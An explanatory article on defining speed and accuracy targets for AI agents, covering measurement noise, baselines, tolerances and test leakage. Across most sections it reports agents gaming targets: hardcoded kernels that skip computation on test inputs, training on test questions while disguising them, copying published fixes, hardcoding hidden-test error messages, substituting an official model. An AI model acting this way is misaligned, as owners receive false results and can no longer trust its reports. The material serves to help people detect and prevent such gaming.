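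The researchers also tracked a pattern of activity inside the model that they had linked to desperation. The activity rose after each failure, peaked when the model considered cheating, and subsided once the tests passed. To test whether the pattern caused the cheating, they artificially strengthened it on a set of similar tasks, and the model cheated more. Strengthening a pattern linked to calm made it cheat less. Anthropic does not claim that the model feels anything. More practically for an owner, strengthening the desperation pattern sometimes led to cheating even though the model's written reasoning stayed methodical and showed no sign of pressure.

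Zhong and colleagues report how many of the original, solvable tasks the agents passed but not how often they cheated on them, and Anthropic describes only tasks with impossible constraints, so neither experiment shows how much of the gaming came from the target being impossible. Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004) made a controlled comparison with people in *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*. They asked 154 students to form words from seven letters in one minute, over seven rounds. Some were told to do their best. Others had a goal of nine words, which only about the top tenth of a pilot group had reached, and some of these earned $2 for each round in which they met it. The students then marked their own work, apparently in complete anonymity.

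In rounds where students had found eight valid words, one short of the goal, those told to do their best falsely claimed nine in 15% of cases. The share was 34% for students given a goal and 48% for those also paid for reaching it. Each percentage comes from only about 30 cases. Even with the paid goal, 70% of the students never overstated their result.

The payoff example does not explain why near misses mattered so much, because under a bar eight words earn as little as three and the gain from lying is the same. Among students who both lied and admitted a miss at least once, the rounds they lied about contained 7.5 valid words on average, while the rounds they reported honestly contained 5.0. Schweitzer and colleagues suggest that small lies are easier to justify and near misses harder to admit. There is no particular reason to expect agents to share this psychology, but near misses still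 matter because small measurement errors can turn them into passes.

### Finding out what is achievable

For some programs the owner can calculate a limit before any work starts. A kernel has to read its inputs from the GPU's memory and write its results back, and memory has a maximum rate. Suppose a kernel must move 2 GB and the memory can deliver 3.35 TB per second, which is 3,350 GB per second:

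shortest possible time = 2 GB ÷ 3,350 GB/s ≈ 0.6 ms

If the baseline takes 1.5 ms, the largest possible speedup is 1.5 ÷ 0.6 = 2.5x. A 2x target means running in 0.75 ms, which requires the kernel to use memory at about 80% of its maximum rate. That is demanding but possible. The agent could not honestly meet a 3x target, and a reported 3x speedup would be a sign that something is wrong.

Arithmetic also limits the possible speedup. If the kernel also has to perform 60 billion operations on a processor that can do 60 trillion per second, it needs at least 1 ms, however fast the memory is. The kernel can't finish in less than the longer of the two times, so the owner could ask for a speedup of at most 1.5x.

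The 2 GB should be the least data the kernel can move and still produce the required output, reading each input once and writing each result once. If the agent may store numbers in half as many bytes, the kernel has to move only 1 GB and the memory limit rises to 5x. The owner should therefore decide whether lower precision is acceptable before calculating the limit.

Researchers at Nvidia use the same calculation to guide agents. In *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026) call the limit the speed of light. They note that a profiler, which shows where a program spends its time, describes only the current version and can't show whether a different approach would be much faster. The distance to the limit can show this, at least roughly.

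Hari and colleagues also use the limit to decide when to stop. On 59 KernelBench problems, they ended work on a kernel once it came close to the limit or stopped improving. This cut the text the models had to process by 19% to 43% and kept at least 95% of the average speedup. An owner can do the same instead of setting a fixed bar, for example by telling the agent to stop once it is within 20% of the limit.

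Ordinary programs rarely have such a clean limit, but a rough version of the calculation still works. Suppose the order program spends 6.0 of its 10.0 seconds reading the file, and the owner won't allow changes to the file or the disk. Even if everything else took no time, the program would still need 6.0 seconds. That is a speedup of 1.67x, so the 2x target would be out of reach. This reasoning is known as Amdahl's law. Accuracy has limits too. If 12% of the reference answers are wrong, a classifier that gets every case right will score 88%.

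If the owner can't calculate what is achievable, they can look at what someone has already achieved, as GSO does with its experts. An expert's result proves that the level can be reached, but only under the same conditions. Chen and colleagues ran GSO's expert patches three times on each of four types of cloud machine. The patch beat the original code in every run on 91 of the 102 tasks, but on only 39 tasks did it also meet the benchmark's minimum gain, which is 1.2x on most tests, in every run. An owner who bases the bar on an expert's result should therefore measure that result again on the machine where the agent will be scored.

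An expert's result isn't an upper limit, either. In one GSO task, OpenAI's o4-mini beat the expert's version of code that reads image files. Its version read only the essential information instead of decompressing every frame.

The number of attempts also affects what an agent can achieve. With o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Shetty and colleagues found that a single attempt reached GSO's bar on under 4% of tasks, while the best of eight attempts reached it on over 12%. Chen and colleagues pooled ten public submissions on the 450 GSO and SWE-fficiency tasks whose expert patches had held up on all machines, and found that at least one submission matched or beat the expert on 384 of them. A level reached by pooling ten agents' results may still be well beyond one agent in one run.

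If the owner has no basis for choosing a bar, it is probably best to start without one. The agent first does as well as it can within a fixed time, and the owner sets a bar for further work only after carefully reading and measuring the result. The GSO leaderboard calls its 95% threshold a "knob for difficulty", and the owner can adjust a speed target in the same way. If a 1.6x speedup would be useful, setting the bar there instead of at 2x makes the honest 1.7x from the payoff example a success.

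### The margin for chance

Work that falls short of a reachable bar can still pass, because every measurement involves some luck. Suppose a classifier gets 87% of all messages right, and the owner tests it on 200 messages drawn at random. It will get 174 right on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.8. It has about a 12.2% chance of getting 180 or more right, and so meeting a 90% target. In ten independent tries, the chance of at least one such score is 1 − 0.878¹⁰, or about 73%.

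An owner who needs good evidence that the true accuracy is at least 90% must therefore require a test score above 90%. The usual approach is a one-sided test at 95% confidence, which sets the required score so that a classifier with a true accuracy of exactly 90% would reach it less than 5% of the time. A less accurate classifier would reach it even less often.

| Test messages | Correct answers needed | Score needed | Chance that a classifier with 92% true accuracy passes |
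|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 188 | 94% | 18% |
| 2,000 | 1,823 | 91.15% | 92% |

A common shortcut, which treats the observed score as normally distributed, puts the bar at 93% for 200 messages. That is too lenient, because a classifier whose true accuracy is exactly 90% scores 93% or more about 9% of the time. If the bar is 188 correct answers (94%), that classifier passes 3.2% of the time, and the 87% classifier passes only about 0.1% of the time.

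The last column of the table shows that a strict margin can reject classifiers that are good enough. With 200 messages, a classifier with a true accuracy of 92% is good enough but fails more than four times in five. The owner would then reject honest work and, judging by the bar in the payoff example, increase the incentive to game the target. With 2,000 messages, the same classifier usually passes. If more messages aren't available, the owner has to choose between accepting some classifiers that are slightly too weak and rejecting many that are good enough.

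Speed readings need a margin too, as the order program that averaged 5.2 s showed. If a program's true speedup is 1.9x and single readings have a standard deviation of 4%, one reading is 2.0x or higher about 9% of the time. The best of 20 independent readings reaches 2.0x about 86% of the time.

Averaging is the easy solution, because the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of readings. With 16 readings, the 4% error falls to 1%, and a true speedup of 1.9x will almost never average 2.0x. Being 95% confident that the true speedup is at least 2x requires a single reading of 2.13x, or an average of only 2.03x over 16 readings.

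The owner can also set the margin in the agent's favour. With 4% noise, a patch exactly as fast as the expert's would pass a bar at 100% of the expert's speedup only half the time. At GSO's bar of 95%, it would pass about 89% of the time. The better direction for the margin depends on whether a false pass or a false rejection would do more harm.

Noise matters most when the target gain is small. If single readings vary by 4%, averaging six of them will detect a true gain of 5% nine times in ten, but detecting a gain of 1% as reliably would take about 137 readings. Chen and colleagues reran the expert patches in SWE-Perf, a benchmark that takes its timing tests from projects' existing unit tests. They found a median change in running time of 0.03%, while repeated measurements of the same patch typically varied by 1.4 percentage points. Only 11 of the 140 patches passed the benchmark's own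 test of a real gain on every machine. On GSO the variation was larger, at 3.8 points, but the median patch cut running time by 54%, so noise rarely affected whether a patch measured as faster or slower.

These figures for repeated tries assume that the tries are independent, and often they are not. If a classifier always gives the same answers, running it ten times on the same 200 messages leaves its chance of passing at 12%. If the agent tries ten slightly different versions on those messages, the chance that at least one passes is between 12% and 73%, because a lucky sample helps all of them. Reusing test data also creates a separate problem, because an agent that studies its mistakes and adjusts the classifier to those messages can raise the score well beyond what chance would produce.

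Timings taken close together are rarely independent either. Twenty readings within one quiet minute may all be fast for the same reason, so taking the best of them adds less than the calculation suggests. Averaging them also helps less, because if the machine runs 4% fast throughout, the average will be 4% too high. Spreading the readings over several hours and alternating between the baseline and the new program removes much of this shared error.

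Forbidding repeated tries would be a mistake because an agent needs feedback to improve its work. The owner can let the agent measure as often as needed but base the final decision only on a separate acceptance run. In that run, the owner measures the one version the agent submitted, using new timings or new test messages. A version whose true result is 1.9x then has only the chance of passing that a single measurement gives it, however many times the agent measured beforehand.

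The same problem arises if the owner repeats the acceptance run after every failure. With a bar of 188 out of 200, a classifier that is exactly 90% accurate has a 3.2% chance of passing a single run, but a 28% chance of passing at least one of ten. To prevent this, the owner can fix the number of runs in advance and divide the allowed 5% chance of a false pass among them. With five runs, each on new messages, each run can have at most a 1% chance of a false pass, which raises the bar from 188 to 190.

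## Defining a speed target: baseline, inputs, correctness and what the clock covers

A margin for chance makes a measured 2x speedup more believable, but the owner still has to define 2x. The request to make the order program twice as fast leaves open which version of the old program is the baseline, which files the new one has to process, how closely its output must match, and when the clock starts and stops. These choices can change the reported speedup far more than noise does.

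### The baseline

A recheck of KernelBench, the benchmark of 250 operations that Sakana used, shows how much a measured speedup depends on the baseline. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked seven AI models to write a faster kernel for each operation and counted the fastest correct kernel from each model's five attempts. Under the benchmark's usual rules, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, achieved an average speedup of 1.43x over PyTorch. The researchers then turned on TF32, a faster PyTorch mode, for the baseline and tested the kernels on hidden inputs. GPT-5.5's average fell to 0.88x, which means its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average, although they were still faster on 53% of the problems.

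A standard 32-bit number has a sign bit, 8 bits for its magnitude and 23 bits for its digits. In TF32 mode, matrix multiplication uses only the first 10 of those 23 bits, which leaves about three reliable decimal digits instead of seven. The number 1.0001, for example, becomes 1. The lower precision lets the GPU use its Tensor Cores, which multiply small blocks of numbers at once, and run large multiplications up to eight times as fast. Most neural networks work equally well with or without TF32, but MONAI's *Precision and Accelerating*, a guide for developers of medical-imaging software, warns that some users have seen significant effects.

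PyTorch leaves TF32 off for matrix multiplication by default, according to its *Numerical accuracy* (2026), although Zhang and colleagues describe TF32 speed as what practitioners actually get. The developers recommend turning it on if a network doesn't need full precision. KernelBench had therefore compared the kernels with PyTorch's default setting, while the recheck used the recommended one.

The comparison an owner needs depends on the production settings. If production already uses TF32, an agent gains nothing by switching it on. Otherwise the gain is real, but the owner could have had it by changing one line. It makes sense to try such changes before measuring the baseline, so that the target covers only the remaining work.

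The new baseline alone affected 21.2% of the 250 problems, the hidden inputs alone 11.6%, and both 2.4%. A problem counted as affected if at least one of the seven models lost half or more of its speedup or had a kernel fail on the hidden inputs. On chains of several operations, which often include a matrix multiplication, the new baseline cut GPT-5.5's average speedup from 1.67x to 0.88x, and the hidden inputs then lowered it only slightly, to 0.85x. On single operations, the hidden inputs cut it from 1.37x to 1.17x, and the new baseline then lowered it to 0.90x.

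The comparison may be unfair to kernels that leave matrix multiplication to Nvidia's own library. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their correction penalises models that do this. They changed how they timed the baseline but left the kernels as they were. If a kernel's multiplications still ran at full precision, it looked slower partly because of a setting that only the baseline had.

A second experiment made the comparison fairer by using BF16, a 16-bit number format for which PyTorch uses the Tensor Cores by default. The researchers told the models to optimise for it. GPT-5.5 then averaged 1.63x on chains of operations and 1.12x on complete networks, but still only 0.90x on single operations. According to the researchers, multiplication takes half as long in BF16, so merging the other steps saves a larger share of the time.

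That is probably only part of the explanation. In their worked example, the same approach gave 0.21x against the TF32 baseline and 1.70x in BF16. They estimate that the steps it merged took only 0.15 ms of the baseline's 0.95 ms. Merging them seems unlikely to make the program almost five times slower, but leaving a multiplication at full precision could. An owner can avoid this uncertainty by running both programs with the same settings and telling the agent which precision it may use.

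The study has other limits. The models wrote each kernel in one go, without compiling or timing it, so agents that test and revise their work would probably do better. All the measurements come from one type of GPU, and none covers training networks.

An owner can make the baseline harder to beat by using PyTorch's compiler, which merges operations before running them. PyTorch normally runs each operation separately, which is called eager mode. Zhang and colleagues used eager mode as the baseline, partly because the compiler fails on some programs. *Dr. Kernel* (2026), a study of training models to write kernels, reports that trivial changes that give a small gain over eager mode usually don't beat the compiler. In *LLM4LLM*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured their agent's kernels against both baselines on 100 KernelBench tasks. With its best-performing model, the agent beat eager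 mode on 97 tasks and the compiler on 76.

### Inputs and correctness

GPT-5.5's highest reported speedup on KernelBench, 374x, came from a kernel that did no computation on the test input. The operation was ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves all others unchanged. KernelBench tests it on random numbers between 0 and 1, which ReLU doesn't change. GPT-5.5's kernel returned any input of the test's exact size, 4,096 by 393,216, unchanged and ran a real ReLU kernel for any other size.

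Exposing this shortcut required changing the input values while keeping the size the same, because the real kernel would have run at other sizes. Zhang and colleagues tested every kernel on the original numbers, on the same numbers multiplied by 3 and by 0.01, and on their negatives. ReLU should turn all the negative numbers into zeros, but GPT-5.5's kernel returned them unchanged. Across all the models and problems, the negated inputs exposed the most failures.

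The researchers did not vary the input sizes, because writing a kernel for one size is normal engineering. In one problem, GPT-5.5 wrote a loop for exactly 64 channels, which let the compiler optimise it more fully, and got a genuine speedup of 2.2x. The kernel would give wrong results with more channels. An owner who needs other sizes has to say so and test them, as well as varying the values.

A failure on the hidden inputs isn't always a hack. One GPT-5.5 kernel calculated a variance by subtracting two nearly equal numbers, a well-known source of rounding errors. Its error was below 0.0001 on the original inputs but reached 0.236 on inputs three times as large. An honest programmer could easily make this mistake, but the kernel would still be as unusable as a hacked one.

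Kernels can also pass all four sets of inputs and still be wrong. After both corrections, 453 of the winning kernels were still faster than PyTorch, and the researchers had two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, read the kernels' code. Both models flagged the same six as hacks. The researchers reviewed these manually, confirmed four, and accepted the other two as legitimate kernels for a fixed size. The four confirmed hacks are under 1% of the 453, but that understates the number of faulty kernels, because Claude alone flagged another eight that the researchers describe as incorrect simplifications whose errors stayed within the tolerance.

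One of the four confirmed hacks, a kernel by Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 with an 8.3x speedup, had to average about a billion values. It paired the predictions with the wrong targets, but the average came out almost right because the test data were random. A test that compares only a total or an average can easily miss such errors. If the owner of the order program checked only the grand total, a program that credited orders to the wrong customers would pass.

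Another of the four, by GPT-5.5, calculated running products along rows of 32,768 numbers and stopped once the product reached zero. Zhang and colleagues count it as a hack, though its output is correct for ordinary finite numbers, since anything times zero is zero. But the reported 4.3x speedup depends on the test inputs. The product of random numbers between 0 and 1 becomes too small for the computer to distinguish from zero within about 150 steps. If the product didn't reach zero, the kernel would have to process the whole row and would lose this advantage. The inputs for timing, like those for testing correctness, should therefore resemble the inputs in production.

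The models had seen the code that generates the test inputs. When the researchers removed this code from the instructions for these four problems and had the models write new kernels, the hacks disappeared. Four problems are too few to show how well this works in general.

The owner also has to decide how closely the output must match the reference. Exact equality is too strict for most numerical programs, because computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. Zhang and colleagues allowed differences of about 0.001, ten times KernelBench's default, because correct kernels that sum many numbers can exceed the stricter limit. The tolerance must also suit the permitted precision. The TF32 mode can change each input by almost 1 part in 1,000, so a tolerance of 1 part in 10,000 might reject a kernel for using it even when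 the owner allows it.

### Slow baselines and unnecessary work

After the false speedups of February 2025, Sakana examined KernelBench itself. Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, ran a newer kernel-writing system on 200 of the tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13x. When they excluded the 88 tasks they considered compromised, the average fell to 1.49x. For most of these 88 tasks, a language model had judged the PyTorch baseline to be inefficient. Some had outputs that were close to zero or hardly varied with the input.

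One excluded task was multiplication by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except along its diagonal. This only requires scaling each row of the other matrix, but the baseline performed a full matrix multiplication. The system's kernel scaled the rows directly and was 51 times as fast. The kernel did all the necessary work, so the mistake was in the choice of baseline. A better line of PyTorch would have achieved much of the speedup.

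Another task included a softmax, which turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1. Here each list contained only one number, so its share was always 1, whatever the earlier steps produced. The system's kernel hardcoded the 1, applied the two simple steps that followed, and reached a reported speedup of 124x. Its source code still contains the loops for the earlier steps, but nothing uses their result, so someone skimming the code could think it does the full computation.

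Lange and colleagues call both kernels cheating. That seems too harsh, since even the softmax kernel gives the right answer for any normal input. The task amounted to computing a constant in a roundabout way. Zhang and colleagues excluded three further problems whose correct output is always zero. GPT-5.5 had recognised this and returned zeros, for speedups of 71x, 34x and 235x. Testing on hidden inputs could not have caught these kernels, because their output was always correct.

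The ReLU kernel is different because it skips necessary work and gives wrong answers on inputs that the operation has to handle, so it is useless however fast it runs. The owner can still use a program that is right on every input they care about, even if a slow baseline makes its speedup misleading. Before setting a target, the owner can run the baseline on several inputs to see whether the output changes, and ask someone who knows the field whether they would have written it that way.

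People can reasonably disagree about whether a baseline is too slow. Sakana's audit excluded KernelBench's task for GELU, a function common in language models, because its baseline was inefficient. Zhang and colleagues present a GPT-5.5 kernel for the same function, with a speedup of 8.5x, as an example of genuine optimisation. PyTorch's eager mode runs the function as seven separate steps, and the GPT-5.5 kernel combines them into one. If the company's own code runs the seven steps, the gain is real. The drop from 3.13x to 1.49x shows how much the average depends on the choice of tasks, not how much of it came from cheating.

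### What the clock covers

Zhang and colleagues compile each kernel before they start the clock. They then run it three times untimed, so that the GPU reaches a steady speed and its caches fill, and average the times of the next ten runs. This method suits a kernel that will run millions of times. But suppose the order program starts afresh every hour, and the agent's version needs 8 seconds to compile at each start and 5 seconds to run. The company waits 13 seconds instead of 10, although a clock that skips compilation shows a 2x speedup. If the company can compile the program once and reuse the result, it does get the 2x speedup on later runs.

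Time spent moving data can also make the overall speedup much smaller. Suppose a GPU computation takes 2 milliseconds and copying its data to and from the GPU takes another 6. Halving the computation time reduces the total from 8 milliseconds to 7, a speedup of 1.14x. Leaving out the copying is reasonable only if the data would be on the GPU anyway. The clock also has to run until the GPU has finished, which requires the synchronisation that o3 disabled in METR's test. Lange and colleagues note that with very small kernels, the main processor's overhead can take up most of the measured time, which makes the timing a poor measure of the kernel's own speed.

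A new component can be faster than the original when timed alone but slower inside the full program. Zeng and colleagues describe an agent's kernel for one layer of an image-recognition network that clearly beat the original when tested separately, on fresh data that the GPU had to fetch from its main memory. In the complete network, the previous layer had just produced the data, so it was still in the GPU's much faster cache. The original layer benefited from the cache, the new kernel lost its advantage, and the whole network ran slower with the new kernel.

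Even if a component keeps its speedup, the whole program may run only slightly faster. By Amdahl's law, doubling the speed of a part that takes 20% of the running time gives an overall speedup of only 1 ÷ 0.9 = 1.11x. An owner who wants the whole program to run twice as fast should time the whole program.

*FastKernels* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' kernels with the ones that production software already uses, on 384 tasks from 47 AI model designs. Five agents achieved average speedups of 1.6x to 6.6x on separate kernels, but at most 1.25x when the kernels ran inside complete models. Only 20% of the winning sets of kernels ran correctly inside complete models without changes.

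A target based on the separate kernel tests would also have led an owner to choose the wrong agent. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, matched or beat a rival called KDA at every level of those tests, but KDA scored three times as high in complete models. That score combines speed with correctness and the share of models that work, so it does not mean KDA's models were three times as fast.

Zeng and colleagues report much larger speedups for complete language models, averaging 3.91x on one type of GPU and 6.98x on a newer one. Their agent accepted a new kernel only if it made the whole model faster, which may have helped. But much of the difference is probably due to the baselines, which were eager PyTorch for Zeng and colleagues and production kernels for Oliaro and colleagues. When Zeng and colleagues compared their attention kernels with specialised ones written by experts, the agent's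 kernels were competitive in several settings and slower in others.

"Faster" can also mean a shorter wait for each job or more jobs per hour. If the order program processes two files side by side, it may finish twice as many per hour while each still takes 10 seconds. That helps clear a backlog but doesn't help a customer waiting for one table. Oliaro and colleagues multiply the two speedups and take the square root. An agent that doubles the number of jobs per hour but also doubles the wait gets √(2 × 0.5) = 1, which earns no credit. An owner who cares about only one should name it in the target and perhaps set a limit on the other.

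### Combining several speedups

Suppose an agent works on four programs that each take 10 seconds. It slows three of them to half speed, a speedup of 0.5x, and speeds up the fourth by 100x.

| Way of combining | Result |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean: (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 100) ÷ 4 | 25.4x |
| Geometric mean: fourth root of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 100 | 1.88x |
| Median | 0.5x |
| Total time: 40 s ÷ 60.1 s | 0.67x |

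The arithmetic mean is the worst choice here because a single extreme value dominates it. In the geometric mean, a doubling and a halving cancel out, so it fairly summarizes unrelated tasks, but it doesn't reveal the overall slowdown here or in the GSO example. An owner who wants to save computing time should compare total times, with each program weighted by how often it runs. When all the programs start with the same running time, as here, this gives the same result as GSO's harmonic mean.

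Averages of real results can differ almost as much. On the 100 KernelBench tasks, Zeng and colleagues report an arithmetic mean speedup of 22.2x over eager mode, a geometric mean of 2.7x and a median of 1.7x for the same kernels. All three are correct, but a reader who sees only "22x faster" will expect far too much from a typical kernel.

Even a geometric mean is sensitive to a few very large values. Keeping the problems with an output of zero, which were 3 in 100, would have raised GPT-5.5's average on the chains of operations from 0.85x to about 0.98x.

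An average speedup that counts only correct results can also rise when more results fail. Tightening the tolerance from 0.001 to 0.0001 reduced the share of GPT-5.5's solutions to the single-operation problems that were correct from 99% to 83%, but raised the average speedup from 0.90x to 1.25x, because the stricter check mostly removed slow kernels that add up many numbers. An owner should therefore decide in advance how to count a failure. If the company would keep the old program after a failure, 1x is a sensible value.

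### Side conditions and the full definition

An agent can often gain speed by giving up something the target doesn't mention. Zhang and colleagues found that 28% of the best model's correct kernels increased the GPU's peak memory use. A kernel that is twice as fast but needs three times the memory may crash when it shares the GPU with other work. Using more memory doesn't always make a kernel faster, either. One kernel by Google's Gemini 3 Flash stored rearranged copies of a network's data to avoid a step that Nvidia's library already handled efficiently. It used 1.81 times as much memory as the original and ran at about a quarter of the speed.

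A memory limit is a side condition, a requirement that must hold along with the numeric target. For the order program, the owner might require that peak memory stay below 4 GB, which would still leave room for an index of customers. The harness can measure peak memory and running time on the same inputs.

A speed target has to fix:

- the baseline, including its version, settings and hardware, after the owner has tried the obvious improvements
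- the inputs for timing and for testing, and the other sizes and values that the program must handle
- the reference output, the tolerance and the lowest precision the agent may use
- when the clock starts and stops, how many warm-up runs come first, and whether start-up, compilation and data transfer count
- whether the speedup applies to one component or the whole program, and to the time per job or the number of jobs per hour
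- how to combine several speedups and count failures
- limits on memory and on anything else the agent could trade for speed

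## Defining an accuracy target: which cases count, and which answers the agent can find

A target of 90% accuracy is as underspecified as a target of 2x. The owner has to decide which cases the agent's program must get right, which of them count in the total, and where the agent may look for answers.

### Which cases

Suppose the company wants a program that picks out urgent customer messages. The test set has 200 messages, of which 16 are urgent. A program that always answers "not urgent" gets the other 184 right. Its accuracy is 92%, so it meets the target without finding any urgent messages.

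A more useful program finds 12 of the 16 urgent messages and wrongly flags 18 of the others. It gets 12 + 166 = 178 right, or 89%, and misses the target. Two other measures show that it is better:

recall = urgent messages found ÷ all urgent messages

balanced accuracy = (share of urgent messages right + share of other messages right) ÷ 2

| Program | Accuracy | Recall | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
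| Always "not urgent" | 92% | 0% | 50% |
| Always "urgent" | 8% | 100% | 50% |
| Finds 12 of 16, with 18 false alarms | 89% | 75% | 83% |

Recall alone is as easy to game as accuracy, because a program that flags everything finds every urgent message. Balanced accuracy gives a program that flags everything or nothing only 50%, but it can be high even when a program raises many false alarms. If a program gets 90% of each kind of message right, its balanced accuracy is 90%. Out of 1,000 messages with the same mix, it finds 72 of the 80 urgent ones and wrongly flags 92 of the other 920, so more than half of its alarms are false. An owner who knows how many false alarms the staff can handle can add that limit as a side condition, for example a recall of at least 90% with at most 50 false alarms per 1,000 messages.

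Recall needs a wider margin for chance than accuracy, because only the urgent messages count towards it. With 16 urgent messages and a true recall of 75%, measured recall has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. The owner can reduce this error by adding urgent messages to the test set, but plain accuracy on that set will then no longer match accuracy in production.

### Which denominator

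Suppose a program gets 174 of the 200 messages right, which is 87%, and crashes on 10 long ones without giving an answer. If the agent leaves those 10 out, the accuracy rises to 174 ÷ 190, or 91.6%, although no answer has changed. If the agent instead keeps them and drops seven wrong answers as "ambiguous", the accuracy still reaches 90%.

Some removals are justified, since some messages in test sets have the wrong reference answer. But an agent that looks for these errors only among the messages its program was marked wrong on will raise the score even if it judges each one fairly, because it never removes messages where the program was marked right only because the reference answer was wrong. The owner should therefore clean the test set before the work starts, or have someone review the messages without knowing how the program did.

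A comparison between agents can change depending on which runs are counted. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents small prediction tasks with a planted shortcut and used AI judges to decide whether each result relied on gaming. Kimi K2.5 gamed 20.8% of all its runs, and GPT-5.4 gamed 50.0%. Kimi K2.5's rate was lower mostly because it often didn't do the task. It logged no experiment in 99 of its 178 judged runs, and it gamed 46.8% of the rest, which is close to GPT-5.4's rate.

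*LeakBench* (2026), a test of agents that build medical prediction models, lists unreadable results and errors separately from the results it could score. For an acceptance decision, the simplest rule is to count every message and treat a missing answer as wrong. If the program may pass difficult messages to a person, the owner needs two numbers, such as 90% accuracy on the messages the program answers and an answer to at least 80% of all messages. Without the second number, the program could meet the accuracy target by answering only the ten easiest messages.

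### Fixes that are already online

An agent can also find the answers instead of working them out. In 2026 Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, checked how often this happened on SWE-bench Pro, a set of coding tasks built from real bugs that programmers have since fixed. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that Claude Opus 4.8, at its "Max" setting, retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successful runs.

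Another AI agent read 731 runs without seeing whether they had passed. It judged that Opus had found the fix on the public web and copied it almost word for word in 57% of the runs, and had taken the fix from the project's version history in 9%. One agent obtained the hidden test files and hardcoded the error message the tests checked for.

Cursor then deleted the old history and blocked the internet, except for access to standard software packages:

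| Benchmark | Model | Open access | Closed | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.8 Max | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
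| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.6 Max | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

If the audited runs are the ones behind the 87.1%, retrieved fixes account for about 55 of those points, yet closing the sources lowered the score by only 14. Opus could apparently have produced most of those fixes anyway, by solving the problem or by remembering the solution from training. Some of the drop may come from losing legitimate help, such as online documentation.

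Cursor made these measurements itself, and Jain gives no error rate for the AI auditor. Cursor also has its own benchmark, built from private code, which the article recommends. But Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro. The results also depend on the prompt, since the model made more attempts to find the fix when told to keep working without stopping.

A pass rate on coding tasks is similar to a classifier's accuracy, but not the same. The message program gives one of two answers, and the harness compares that answer with a known one. A coding agent writes a patch, many different patches can pass the tests, and there is no obvious score for guessing. In both cases, a score based on looked-up answers is as misleading about performance on new cases as a score based on remembered ones. But if the company only wants a known bug fixed, an agent that finds the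 published fix has done good work.

### Agents that train models

An agent that has to train a model can raise its score by training on the test questions, because the model then memorises the answers. It can also skip the training and submit someone else's model. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. It covers post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant.

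Each agent had to improve one of four small base models on one of seven tests, with internet access and ten hours on one GPU. It could score its model on the test as often as it liked. The rules forbade training on test data or submitting anything but a version of the given model. An AI judge read the code afterwards, and a run caught breaking the rules received the untrained model's score, the same as a run that made no improvement.

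In an extended round of runs, the judge flagged training on test data 23 times, across five agents. Rank and colleagues don't give the total number of runs, so the overall rate can't be calculated. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best average score but also the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. Eight of those flags were on HumanEval, a set of programming problems that accounted for only 12 of its runs. If each flag belongs to a different run, it was flagged in two thirds of its HumanEval runs and in 4 of the other 72.

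Some cases were blatant. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of GPQA, a science test, repeated them ten times, and wrote in a code comment that the purpose was to overfit. Opus 4.6 once copied HumanEval problems and added "_custom" to the function names, apparently to disguise them. Other cases were harder to detect. Opus 4.6 used a public training set that contained problems derived from HumanEval, and in another run it checked which test questions its model had failed and wrote training examples to target them.

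At least one pattern looks like a mistake. The public dataset for BFCL, a test of how well models call software functions, has a part labelled "train" that contains the test questions. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained three of the four base models on it. An honest agent could easily do the same, and the score would be just as misleading. An owner can reduce this risk by listing the permitted training data instead of only forbidding the test data.

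Rank and colleagues found one substituted model in these runs. After several failed attempts at training, Kimi K2.5 submitted the official assistant version of its base model and recorded this in a comment in its script. Such a substitution could raise a score considerably, since the official versions averaged 51.1% and the best agent's models only 23.2%. Newer agents come closer to the official versions' scores. *TrainExplorer* (2026) lists 36.5% for an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the base models, against 44.8% for the official version.

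There is still little direct evidence on model training. Rank and colleagues acknowledge that their judge can err in both directions, and they instruct it to count unclear cases as violations. Prasad and colleagues repeated a small part of the experiment without the rules against specific cheats, and the agent cheated in four of five runs. The cheating runs scored 70% to 99% on HumanEval within four hours, while a run with the rules reached 53% in ten hours.

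Gains on such a target can overstate how much a model has improved, even when the agent doesn't cheat. One of the base models scored 8.5% on GPQA, where guessing would give 25%, because base models often fail to answer in the required format. Teaching a model the format raises its accuracy without improving its knowledge of science. Showing the base models a few worked examples raised their average over all seven tests from 7.5% to 18.1%, more than many agents achieved by training. As with speed, an owner should try these simple changes before measuring the baseline.

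### Answers hidden in the data

Training data can reveal test answers even if it contains no test messages. Suppose one customer marks everything as urgent. If the owner splits the messages at random, that customer's messages land in both the training set and the test set. A program can then score well by learning to label that customer's messages urgent, but this won't help with messages from new customers. Near-identical messages cause the same problem when one is in the training set and another is in the test set, because the program can copy the answer.

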